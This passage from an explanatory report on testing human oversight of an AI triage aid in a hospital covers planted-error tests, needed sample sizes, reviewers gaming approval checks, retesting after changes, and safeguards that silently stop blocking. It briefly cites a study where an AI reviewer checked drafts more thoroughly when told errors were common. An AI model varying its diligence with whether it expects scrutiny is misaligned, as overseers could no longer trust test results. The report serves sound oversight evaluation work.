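Jarmak also opposes combining different aspects of control into a single score, because each failure needs a different repair. An aid whose users miss errors may need a new screen, while one whose outcomes can't be traced needs better records. The hospital could likewise respond to B's failure by redesigning it, keeping the quick screen for most patients but asking the nurse to choose first when the patient has chest pain or another danger sign. Jarmak favours this kind of targeted interruption, and warns that teams which judge a safeguard only by user satisfaction will tend to remove the feature that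 makes it work.

### Why good results may not last

Like the drivers in the simulator, nurses who expect errors will probably be more alert than usual. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more of a draft when the researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common. That experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but if nurses react the same way, planted-error tests would overstate how well they normally catch errors.

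The rarer the errors, the more cases a test needs. To collect 40 results on wrong proposals, a team needs 200 cases if one proposal in five is wrong, or 20 for each of ten nurses. If one in 50 is wrong, it needs 2,000. A compromise is to run the main test with frequent errors and a smaller one at a realistic rate, to estimate how much the main test overstates the design's performance. Nurses should agree beforehand to take part in a study that may include errors, without being told how many.

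Practice can also change the result, because nurses may get faster at checking or find ways around the check. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers who must give a reason for each approval may learn to type meaningless text. Users of version A could learn to pick any level just to reveal the aid's proposal. When the hospital repeats the test after a few months, it should look for first choices made within a second or two.

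A sample can leave out the people most likely to suffer from mistakes. Of the British doctors surveyed, 38 per cent reported more errors in AI-written notes when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35 per cent reported more when the patient had a complex medical history. If the triage tests used only straightforward adult cases, a good average would be little evidence of how well the system works for an elderly patient whose daughter answers the questions. The team should plant errors in such cases and report the results separately. It should also ask patients and carers to review the scenarios, because they may know relevant facts that never reach the nurse's screen.

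A test result applies only to the version, users and setting tested. Helmer and colleagues say that testing must be repeated whenever the context of use changes, possibly at short notice and in the field. Jarmak would repeat the permission tests after changes to what the system can do or who may authorise it, and the interviews after changes to its users, interface or procedures. The triage aid's team should therefore repeat the control tests after software updates, run a new tracing audit if the record-keeping supplier changes, and return to the first interviews if the aid moves to a children's hospital.

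Safeguards can also stop working without a planned update. Jarmak describes a check that was supposed to block changes to code until someone had reproduced the fault. The check stopped blocking changes when a program it depended on was missing. Jarmak advises teams to disable each part of a safeguard on purpose, in an isolated copy, and see what happens. In the hospital's copy, a tester could disconnect the link between the nurse's screen and the queue, reject a proposal, and see whether the patient moves anyway.
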